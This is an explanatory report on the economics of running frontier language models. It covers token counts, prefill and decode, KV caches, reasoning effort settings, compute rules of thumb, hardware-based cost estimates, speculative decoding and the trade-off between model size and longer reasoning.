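# How inference costs shape which frontier AI models are deployed, and what that means for oversight

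## How a language model is run and paid for

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train a model by passing enormous amounts of text through a network of adjustable numbers and changing those numbers until the network predicts the text well. The finished model can answer questions, write software or work at a task for hours. Running the model is called inference, and each word of output occupies expensive chips for a fraction of a second. Training is a large one-time cost, while inference adds a small cost with every request.

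For the most capable models, known as frontier models, the cost of running a model now influences decisions that once depended mainly on the cost of training it. Developers consider it when deciding how large to make their models, how long to let them reason, and which ones to sell to whom. It also affects the people who oversee AI, since anyone who tests or monitors a model has to run it.

### Tokens and parameters

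A model handles text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

The adjustable numbers in a language model are called parameters. Llama 3 70B, whose design Meta has published, has 70 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). To process one token, the chips perform multiplications and additions using these numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

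Some models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only part of their network for each token. Designers split much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for instance, stores 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token, so it needs as much memory as other models of its total size but much less computation.

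### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer pastes in a 4,000-token contract (about 2,800 words) and asks whether they can get out of it before the end of the year.

In the first stage, prefill, the chips process all 4,000 tokens in parallel. For each token, the model computes "keys" and "values", numbers it uses to refer back to that token when processing later ones, and stores them in the KV cache. The second stage, decode, produces the output one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chips must fetch the parameters from memory again, along with the whole KV cache, which grows by one entry at each step. *BridgeKV* (2026), a paper on using a different model for each stage, says that the model's cost is incurred once per request in prefill and once per output token in decode.

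Llama 3 70B would need somewhat more arithmetic to read the 4,000-token contract (prefill) than to write a 3,300-token reply (decode). But prefill can take roughly one pass through the model's 140 gigabytes of parameters, while decode takes 3,300. So arithmetic limits prefill, while decode is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move from its memory to its arithmetic units. During decode, those units spend much of their time waiting for data.

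Operators reduce the waste by serving many requests together in a batch, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for every request. Batching helps less with the KV cache. imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains that each user needs a separate cache, and that these caches become the main burden when there are many users or long documents. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for Llama 3 70B takes up 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000. A single very long conversation can therefore need almost a third as much memory as the model itself.

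The size of the cache depends as much on a model's design as on its number of parameters. Llama 2 7B, an older model with a tenth of the parameters, needs 2.1 gigabytes for the same 4,000 tokens, more than its successor. The newer model needs less because the parts of the network that look back at earlier text share keys and values in groups, while in the older design each part keeps its own. Patel and Singh interpret the whole succession of such designs as a response to hardware, with each step making decode cheaper.

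The operator can also keep a cache after the request ends. If the customer asks a second question about the same contract, the operator can load the stored keys and values and skip prefill for the contract. *Tutti* (2026), a paper on keeping such caches on cheaper storage, reports that this reuse cuts the cost per token by up to about 90 per cent.

### Reasoning tokens and effort settings

The customer would probably see only a small part of the 3,300-token reply to the contract question. Current frontier models usually work a problem out in reasoning tokens before they answer. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Reasoning models*, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the difficulty of the problem. OpenAI does not show them to developers but charges for them as output. In an example from a reply on the company's forum, under the heading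 *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, the model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and gives a 300-token answer, and the customer pays for about 3,300 tokens.

A model generates reasoning tokens during decode, just as it generates other output tokens, and stores their keys and values in the cache.

Developers offer an effort setting that lets customers influence how many tokens a model writes. Anthropic describes its version as a control over how many tokens its Claude models use in a response, though it does not set a fixed number. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that no level guarantees reasoning on every request, and that even at the highest level, the model may skip reasoning in follow-up steps that only process a tool's result. Two requests at the same setting can therefore differ a good deal in cost.

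The range between settings is wide. The testing company behind Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* ran that OpenAI model through its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests in coding, science and office work, at all five levels:

| Effort setting | Index score | Output tokens, whole index | Wait before the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3 seconds |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6 seconds |
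| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 37 seconds |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 97 seconds |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 200 seconds |

Every row uses the same model parameters. Raising the effort setting from low to medium adds nine points and uses about 8 million more tokens, while raising it from xhigh to max adds two points and uses 22 million more. A score reported for "GPT-6 Astra" without an effort setting could be anywhere from 43 to 57.

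### Two rules of thumb for counting operations

Most compute estimates use two short formulas from Kaplan and colleagues. The only input to either is the number of active parameters, N.

Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters, because each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition. Llama 3 70B therefore uses about 140 billion FLOP for each input or output token.

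Training takes about 6N FLOP per token of training text. The model first predicts the token, which costs the usual 2N. A second pass then runs backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change, and costs about twice as much, 4N. Over D training tokens the total is 6 × N × D, which is why people call it the 6ND rule. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, so

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

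A European Commission example agrees with the rule. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces the Commission's figure of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives the same number. For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, as in the calculations of *NITP* (2026), a paper on a new training method. Using Mixtral's total parameter count would overestimate the compute by a factor of more than three.

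The rules are rough and leave out the work of looking back over earlier tokens, which is minor for short texts but grows with length. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions of thousands of training runs, notes that the true multiplier usually lies between 5 and 8, which would put Llama 3 70B's training compute between 5.3 and 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A larger problem is that outsiders often don't know N. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra.

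Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference (6ND against 2ND), so a model has used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Llama 3 70B reaches that point at 45 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a statement by Google that its products together process 1.2 billion tokens a second. At that rate, a single model would process 45 trillion tokens in about ten and a half hours. Google spreads the load over many models, and cached tokens skip most of the arithmetic, so no actual model has necessarily done this. Still, in normal use, a widely used model will process enough tokens to match its training compute.

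### Two ways to buy capability

A developer that wants better answers can spend money once on training compute to make a better model. It can instead spend the money on inference compute for each task, so that the model can write more reasoning tokens or make several attempts.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) observes that a larger model costs more to run on every request, even trivial ones, whereas a model can use a thousand times the usual amount of reasoning on a deep mathematical problem and none extra on a question that needs only intuition. Training is also a fixed cost, which a developer can spread over all its customers. Longer reasoning adds a cost for each additional customer, and those who can afford it get better answers.

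Making a model and running it overlap, because developers run models during training. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check whether an answer is right, so a developer can have a model write many practice attempts and train on the correct ones. A developer can also have a strong model write or edit synthetic data, which is text that replaces human writing when good human writing is scarce. DeepMind trained its Go program, AlphaGo Zero, on the results of running it. The program's network guided a search through possible moves and countermoves, and the search played better than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search would choose, then ran the search again with the improved network.

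Generating practice attempts can take more compute than training on them. If a developer keeps one attempt in ten, then for each token it finally trains on, it uses 20N operations on generation (ten times 2N) and 6N on training. The 20N is inference compute, but it is also training compute because it went into making the model. A 6ND estimate that counts only the tokens in the final training set omits it, which is a problem when a legal threshold depends on total training compute.

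### Price per token and cost per task

Developers charge per million tokens, with separate prices for input and output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for input already in a cache. At those rates, the question about the contract costs 3.2 cents to read and 13.2 cents to answer, including 12 cents for reasoning. If the customer asks a second question, reading the contract again from the cache costs less than a tenth of a cent.

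The pattern of these prices follows from how the models run. Output costs more than input because decode uses the chips less efficiently, and cached input is cheap because it skips prefill. The exact figures, however, reflect what companies have decided to charge and are weak evidence of what a token costs to produce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge five times as much for output as for input, on GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon respectively, and it would be odd if three companies with different models and different chips all had costs in precisely that ratio. The discount for cached input varies more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price list puts it at a tenth of the normal rate, while for Fable 5.2 it is a fortieth. The Gemini prices also doubled on December 1, 2026, from $2 for input and $10 for output to $4 and $20, on a timetable that Willison (2026), a programmer who follows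 model releases, called "really confusing".

Nor does the price per token settle what a customer pays for a finished piece of work. That is the cost per task: the price per token times the tokens used. An invented example:

- The old model charges $50 per million output tokens and uses 20,000 on a task, which comes to $1.00.
- The new model charges $25 per million and uses 60,000, which comes to $1.50.
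- The price per token has halved, and the task costs half as much again.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the price of cached input cut by 75 per cent and standard input and output prices unchanged. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the cost per task at the highest effort setting still rose 20 per cent, from $3.14 to $3.76, because the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Without the price cut, each task would have cost about $5.16.

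OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with all its token prices set at two and a half times those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that a coding task cost only about 15 per cent more, because the new model used a third as many tokens. At those prices, using a third as many tokens should have made the task cheaper, so presumably many of the tokens Astra saved were cached ones, which cost less. Comparing the cost of two models therefore requires a breakdown of tokens by type or, better, a measured bill for the same work.

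Chips and their memory determine what a token costs to produce, and developers design their models around that cost, as they did with the KV cache. A model that is expensive to run may be sold to a few customers at a high price, or may stay inside the company that made it. Testers face the same costs, and have to decide whether to examine a model at low effort, at max effort, or at a level beyond what an ordinary customer would pay for. Legal thresholds such as the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP count the operations used to make a model, but not those a customer adds by turning up the effort.

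## Estimating what a token costs from the hardware

List prices are weak evidence of what a token costs to produce, but an outsider can estimate the cost in four steps from public facts about the chips and the model.

1. Count the arithmetic in one decode step, in which every user in the batch receives one token, and divide it by the number of FLOP the chips can perform per second.
2. Count the bytes the chips must read from memory in that step, and divide them by the memory bandwidth.
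3. Take the larger of the two times as the length of the step. Chips can fetch data for the next part of the network while they calculate the current part, so the shorter job hides behind the longer one.
4. Divide the batch size by the length of the step to get tokens per second, then divide the hourly cost of the chips by the tokens they produce in an hour.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, writes the first three steps as a single formula. In the simplest case, with short texts, one chip and a model that uses all its parameters for every token:

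time per step = the larger of (p × N ÷ W) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes that each one takes up, W the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the chip's FLOP per second. The first time does not contain b: reading the parameters takes as long for one user as for a hundred. The second grows with every user. The two are equal when

b = p × C ÷ (2 × W)

N cancels out, so for this kind of model the crossover depends only on the chip and the number format. NVIDIA's H100, the chip in most of Erdil's examples, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on two-byte numbers and reads 3.3 terabytes a second from memory, which puts the crossover at about 300 users. Adding users up to that point lowers the cost per token, because the arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle part of the time. Adding more makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost further.

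A mixture-of-experts model has a higher crossover. Each token uses only some of the experts, but different users' tokens go to different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all of them. If each token uses one expert in 32, a single user's token needs about 3 per cent of the experts, while a batch of 100 needs about 96 per cent by Erdil's formula. The chips then have to read nearly all the parameters but do arithmetic for each token with only its active ones, so it takes many more users to keep the arithmetic units busy.

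### A worked example: Kimi K2.6 on one rack

In May 2026, Epoch AI applied this method to Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose parameters anyone can download. The model has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the full set takes up 500 gigabytes. The hardware is NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that together perform 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second on 4-bit numbers and read 576 terabytes per second. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000.

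Reading the parameters once takes 500 gigabytes ÷ 576 terabytes per second, or 0.87 milliseconds. A 1,000-token reply takes 1,000 steps, so the rack spends 868 milliseconds reading parameters however many users share it. Everything else grows with the number of users, B:

| Work for one batch of replies | Time |
|---|---|
| Reading the parameters 1,000 times | 868 ms |
| Reading the KV caches | 0.5 ms × B |
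| Prefill arithmetic | 1 ms × B |
| Decode arithmetic | 0.3 or 0.5 ms × B |

The cache figure comes from reading Kimi's cache 1,000 times. The cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or roughly 0.3 gigabytes for this request. For prefill, the 2N rule gives 64 billion FLOP per token, so processing all 8,000 tokens takes 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 millisecond.

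Epoch AI derives 0.3 milliseconds for decode arithmetic but uses 0.5 when adding up the total. A recalculation from the model's published dimensions (61 layers, 64 attention heads and compressed vectors of 512 numbers) gives 0.28 milliseconds, which supports the lower figure.

Operators can overlap prefill and decode with a technique called chunked prefill. While decode waits for memory, the idle arithmetic units process the next users' input. The time for a batch is then either the total arithmetic time or the total memory-read time, whichever is longer. With Epoch AI's 0.5, the two times are equal when 1.5 × B = 869 + 0.5 × B, at 869 users. With 0.3, they are equal at closer to 1,100 users. Decode alone would need almost 9,800 users to keep the arithmetic units busy with parameter work, so at 869 users most of their work is prefill and attention.

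Beyond the crossover, each user's 1,000 output tokens take 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the rack can produce at most 667,000 output tokens per second, or 769,000 if decode needs only 0.3 milliseconds. Epoch AI's more detailed model, which treats attention separately and includes a technique for producing several tokens per step, gives 610,000 in one passage and 640,000 in another. The highest of these four figures is about a quarter above the lowest.

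The correction for real hardware is larger. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture, and found that the formula overestimated measured performance fivefold on average. The formula fit best when it assumed that chips reach 65 per cent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their stated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Sixty-five per cent of 640,000 is 416,000, close to Epoch AI's final estimate of about 400,000 output tokens per second. Because chips fall further short of their stated bandwidth than of their stated arithmetic speed, the real crossover is well above 869 users. The runs with the highest throughput used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the 400,000 figure is an extrapolation.

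### From tokens per second to dollars

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, a page of the benchmark that Epoch AI drew on, estimates that a GB200 costs $1.86 per chip-hour for a very large cloud company that owns its chips. The figure comes from a July 2026 survey and a model of total cost of ownership. According to SemiAnalysis' *Total cost of ownership*, such a model can include power, cooling, networking, financing and maintenance as well as the purchase price.

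72 chips × $1.86 = $134 per hour

400,000 tokens × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 billion output tokens per hour

$134 ÷ 1,440 million = 9.3 cents per million output tokens

The 9.3 cents also pays for reading the 8 million input tokens that come with each million of output.

Measured costs are several times higher than the 9-cent estimate. On the same kind of rack, with the same input and output lengths, SemiAnalysis finds that Kimi costs 5.8 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together, when each user receives 64 tokens per second. Only one token in nine is output, so this is equivalent to 52 cents per million output tokens, between five and six times the estimate. At 50 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis gives 4 cents, or 36 cents per million output tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* gives 11 cents for the same model, chip and speed, or 99 cents per million output tokens.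 Part of the gap between the estimate and the measurements arises because Epoch AI lets the speed fall as low as 35 tokens per second. Even so, someone budgeting for a real service should start from the measurements and treat 9 cents as a lower limit.

The price of a chip-hour matters just as much. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, reports that the cloud provider CoreWeave lists the GB200 at $10.50 per hour. At that rate, tokens produced at Epoch AI's 400,000 per second would cost 53 cents per million instead of 9. Prices for an older arrangement of similar chips vary less. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* uses $1.73 per hour for a very large owner, $2.07 for a specialist cloud company and $2.60 for a retail customer.

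Dividing the total between input and output requires another assumption. Erdil estimates that decoding short texts uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than prefill. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the measured 52 cents works out to about 20 cents per million output tokens and 4 cents per million input tokens.

### Why faster service costs more

An operator can make each user's tokens arrive faster by serving fewer users at once. The steps get shorter because there are fewer caches to read and less arithmetic to do, but fewer people share the cost of reading the parameters. SemiAnalysis measured the effect for Kimi on two systems built from similar NVIDIA chips:

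| Tokens per second for each user | Users at once, GB200 | Cost per million tokens, GB200 (72 linked chips) | Cost per million tokens, B200 (8 linked chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 1,203 | $0.06 | $0.13 |
| 103 | about 167 | $0.33 | $0.30 |
| 141 | about 27 | $0.70 | $0.77 |

On the GB200, generating tokens a little more than twice as fast costs twelve times as much per token. In another test, reported in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the speed for each user rose about tenfold, from 25 to 260 tokens per second, while each chip's total output fell about thirtyfold.

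Adding chips speeds things up too, since each chip then has a smaller share of the model to read. But the chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer of the network, and the delay grows with the number of chips taking part. Erdil's simplified model assumes four such exchanges per layer, each taking 2 microseconds × (√n − 1) for n chips. For Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of parameters, H100 chips would give:

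| Chips | Reading, per token | Exchanging results, per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Token generation is fastest with 26 chips. Adding more chips raises the cost and slows generation, because the extra delay outweighs the time saved on reading from memory. The time per token with 26 chips is the latency floor, the shortest time that a given model and type of chip can reach at any price.

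For models that use all their parameters, Erdil finds that the shortest time per token rises roughly with the square root of the parameter count. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The 540-billion-parameter version took 32 milliseconds per token at best and the 8-billion-parameter version took 4, so a model 68 times as large took 8 times as long. Erdil also calculates that doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only 20 per cent or less when texts are short. Chips from the company Groq have about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, yet they served models only two to three times faster.

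More recent measurements also suggest delays other than reading from memory. SemiAnalysis calculates that a server with eight B200 chips has enough bandwidth to give a single user of GLM-5, a Chinese open model, about 3,000 tokens per second. The fastest conventional system in its tests, built from newer chips, reached 181. Much of the difference comes from starting and stopping thousands of small programs on the chip. TileRT, software that keeps one program running throughout, reached 340 tokens per second, but it serves only one user at a time on each server.

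Erdil's full model adds the limited bandwidth of the links between chips and finds the lowest cost per token at each speed. The resulting curves, which Erdil calls frontiers, are much steeper than in the simplified model, where the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much as the cheapest. In the full model, with H100s at $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 405B costs $1.31 per million tokens at 61 tokens per second, using 8 chips and a batch of 58. Its maximum speed is 122 tokens per second, on 48 chips serving one user. Those chips cost $96 an hour and would produce about 440,000 tokens an hour, or roughly $220 per million. Costs rise so quickly near the maximum speed that a provider would stop far short of it.

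Customers pay for speed. Erdil found that the speeds providers offered in 2024 made sense if customers valued a token roughly in proportion to the cube of the speed at which it arrived. Any estimate of a token's cost therefore needs to specify the speed.

### Long inputs and long reasoning

Batching does not spread the cost of reading KV caches, which can become the largest expense when texts are long. Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters and a cache of 360 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens of context, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache for every new token. When they serve more than about seven users at once, the chips spend longer reading caches than reading the model's 244 gigabytes of parameters. At $2 per H100-hour, cache reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens.

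DeepSeek-V3 needs about a sixth as much cache per token because it compresses the keys and values. Kimi K2.6 uses the same method. The compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention during decode, so at around 10,000 tokens of context these models can be limited by arithmetic, while an older design would be limited by memory bandwidth. In Epoch AI's model of the GB200 rack, lengthening the input from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens lowers Kimi's crossover from 869 users to 130.

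The effect on total capacity is large. Epoch AI estimates how many output tokens per second all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they ran nothing but Kimi K2.6. With 1,000-token replies throughout:

- 8,000 tokens of input: 20 billion
- 25,000 tokens of input: 6 billion
- 128,000 tokens of input: 500 million

The last figure is one-fortieth of the first. A factor of 16 comes from the longer input per reply, and the remaining factor of 2.5 comes from each token attending to more earlier tokens.

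For AI agents, which work through a task in many short turns, the 500 million figure is probably too low. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent usually resends the same long history with a little added. In a SemiAnalysis test that replays real coding sessions, the median input is 140,000 tokens, and in the median case up to 99.2 per cent of the input could come from a stored cache. Reusing the cache avoids most of the prefill, but the chips still read the whole cache for every output token.

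Reasoning tokens also add to the cache, so a long chain of reasoning costs more than its token count suggests. Suppose a user sends Kimi 8,000 tokens. If the reply is 1,000 tokens, the model reads the cache for an average of 8,500 tokens each time it generates a new one. If the reply is 30,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, the average is 23,000. The longer reply has 30 times as many tokens but requires 81 times as much cache reading. On the GB200 rack with 869 users, each user's share of the total reading, including the parameters, grows about 47-fold. Each token of the longer reply therefore needs nearly 60 per cent more reading time, though the customer usually pays the same price per token.

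Newer designs also change these estimates. In Kimi K3, most attention layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. SemiAnalysis points out that memory use still grows in practice because operators save copies of the summary at intervals (every 32,000 tokens in one popular serving program) so that later requests can reuse them.

### Producing several tokens per step

Speculative decoding produces more than one token per user each time the large model's weights are read. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. It accepts the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. The acceptance rule preserves the large model's probabilities exactly, so output quality does not suffer.

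If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small model drafts g tokens at a time, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per step as

(1 − aᵍ) ÷ (1 − a)

Erdil measured acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At a rate of 0.8, if the small model drafts four tokens per step, each step yields about three tokens. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, the average time per token falls by about half.

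Speculative decoding takes more arithmetic because it checks several tokens at once, so it raises throughput only when memory bandwidth limits decoding, and it doesn't speed up prefill. Epoch AI estimates that it triples decode throughput at a fixed batch size and raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

The saving can be far greater at high speeds. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports a benchmark of a related method, multi-token prediction, in which extra parts of the main model do the drafting. At 150 tokens per second for each user, it cut the cost on GB300 chips from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. This is probably because drafting let the operator run larger batches, serving many more users at once at a speed it could otherwise reach only with very few. An estimate that leaves out speculative decoding can be wrong by a factor of two for slow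 service and twenty for fast service.

### How many chips can act as one

The Kimi example treats 72 chips as one large chip, which works only because fast links connect them. In the H100 generation, a chip can receive 450 gigabytes per second from the other chips in its eight-chip server, but only 50 from chips elsewhere. An operator who spreads each layer across slow links loses much of the speed gained from the extra chips. The operator can instead put different layers on different servers, which makes room for a larger model, but every token must still pass through those servers in turn.

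A larger linked group is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models. Spread over eight chips, Kimi's parameters take up about 62 gigabytes per chip, and every chip reads its share at every step. Spread over 72, each share is about 7 gigabytes, which leaves far more bandwidth and memory for users' caches. For another large model, DeepSeek R1, SemiAnalysis found that the 72-chip system produced up to 4.4 times as much per chip as the eight-chip one, at 125 tokens per second for each user. The measured benefit for Kimi was smaller and less regular. The GB200 produced 139 per cent more per chip at 64 tokens per second, 3 per cent less at 103, and 18 per cent more at 141.

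The size of the linked group also limits how large a model can be at an acceptable speed. The GB200 rack holds 13.4 terabytes, which would take 23 milliseconds to read once at full bandwidth. A model that filled the rack could therefore not exceed 43 tokens per second without speculative decoding. Under Epoch AI's assumptions for real hardware (30 per cent of full bandwidth and a 5-millisecond delay), a speed of 35 tokens per second leaves time to read about 4 terabytes per step. That allows about 8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, if none of the reading time goes to caches. An eight-chip B200 server has a ninth of the bandwidth, and the same calculation gives about 0.9 trillion. These limits are rough, and speculative decoding can raise them up to threefold.

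Current models are large enough for this to matter. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows that B200 servers cannot run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, at 100 tokens per second for each user in long coding sessions. The GB200 rack can, and so can B300 servers, which link no more chips than B200 servers but have more memory per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* shows that none of the systems it has results for could run DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, at 200 tokens per second in the same kind of session.

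### Memory as a share of the bill

The price of the chips depends heavily on memory because decode does. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, rose from 52 per cent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025, while the processor stayed near 13 per cent. Digital Today gives a 90 per cent range of 60 to 67 per cent for the later figure, counting only the uncertainty in memory costs. SemiAnalysis reports a sixfold increase in memory prices within a year.

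Supply is nonetheless growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 is 70 million terabytes per second and is rising 4.1-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The agent figure is based on an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Projecting inference capacity from FLOP alone would have missed much of that growth, though demand for tokens may be growing even faster.

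### Where the estimates go wrong

For most frontier models the main unknown is size, since their developers publish neither the parameter counts nor the design of the cache. Estimating size from the price requires a guess at the profit margin. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 was priced at $30 per million output tokens, 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6 at $4. It guesses that OpenAI has a 50 per cent gross margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost, and infers that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. On those assumptions, GPT-5.5 costs $15 per million output tokens to run, almost four times as much as Kimi K2.6. If OpenAI's margin were 80 per cent, GPT-5.5 would cost $6 per million, only 1.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6.

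Moonshot's prices also cast doubt on the guess that it sells close to cost. It charges $4 per million output tokens, plus a charge for input, while the benchmarks suggest a hardware cost of between 36 cents and $1 with input included. Moonshot may be using older or more expensive chips, leaving many of them idle, or making a good profit, but an outsider can't determine which from the price alone.

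Idle time can easily double the estimated cost per token. Benchmarks measure chips with a steady supply of requests, but real demand rises and falls over the day, and an operator needs enough chips for the busiest hours. If a rack produces only 40 per cent of the tokens it could, each token costs two and a half times as much. A new or little-used model may never have enough simultaneous users to fill a batch, so it can cost more per token than a popular model of the same size.

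Estimates also go out of date within weeks. SemiAnalysis reports that running Qwen3.5 on GB200 racks cost 81 per cent less than it had 30 to 60 days earlier, and running GLM-5.2 and 5.3 on B200 servers cost 53 per cent less. The hardware was the same, so the savings presumably came from better software and settings. New chips change the estimates again. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on one coding test at 160 tokens per second per user, though this is the maker's own best case.

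Relative cost estimates are more reliable than absolute ones because much of the error cancels when two estimates share the same assumptions about idle time and software. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, an analysis of chip costs, uses relative figures for this reason. It divides the ratio of two systems' hourly prices by the ratio of their output at the same speed. An outsider can often say with some confidence that one open model costs three times as much to run as another on the same rack, without knowing whether the cheaper one costs 10 or 50 cents per million tokens.

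## Choosing between a bigger model and longer reasoning

A developer that knows roughly how capable its next model has to be, and how much work customers will give it, can compare designs by their lifetime compute. With N active parameters, D training tokens and T tokens served over the model's life, the two rules of thumb for counting operations add up to

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

The developer wants the combination of model size and reasoning length that reaches the target capability with the least total compute. T counts every token the model reads or writes for anyone, including reasoning tokens, and D counts the tokens it was trained on. Training and inference take equal compute when T = 3D. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites an early figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of about 100 billion tokens a day. After ten months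 at that rate, running a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have taken as much compute as training it.

There are three main ways to reach the target:

- Train a bigger model on more data. N and D both rise, and every token costs more to serve, but the model needs fewer tokens to solve a given problem.
- Overtrain a smaller model. D rises and N falls, so training costs more than it strictly has to and every served token costs less.
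- Train a smaller model on less data and let it reason for longer. The training term shrinks and T grows.

### Overtraining

In 2022 DeepMind worked out how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and data. It found that the two should grow together, at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. This "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio minimises the first term of the formula but doesn't account for the second.

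Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put the second term back. They held the model's quality constant, measured by how well it predicts text, and searched for the N and D with the lowest lifetime compute. For a model as good as a Chinchilla-style one with 30 billion parameters, and 10 trillion tokens of expected use, the best choice was a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data. It needs 28 per cent less compute in total. Working back from those figures gives this breakdown:

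| | 30 billion parameters | 13.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.6 trillion | 4.5 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Serving 10 trillion tokens (FLOP) | 6.0 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Total (FLOP) | 8.8 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²³ |

The smaller model takes 0.8 × 10²³ FLOP more to train but uses 33 billion fewer FLOP per token served, so its total compute is lower after about 2.5 trillion tokens.

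Measuring cost in dollars instead of FLOP strengthens the case for a small model, because chips do much less useful arithmetic per second during decode than during training. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips run at 50 per cent of peak speed in training and 1 per cent when writing output. They found that a Chinchilla-style model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of use needed only 1.3 per cent more FLOP than the best alternative, but cost 36 per cent more. Their 1 per cent figure is pessimistic for a busy service with large batches. Erdil estimates that decode is three to five times less efficient than prefill. If training is about as efficient as prefill, output tokens would cost as much as training once T reached between 0.6D and D, instead of 3D.

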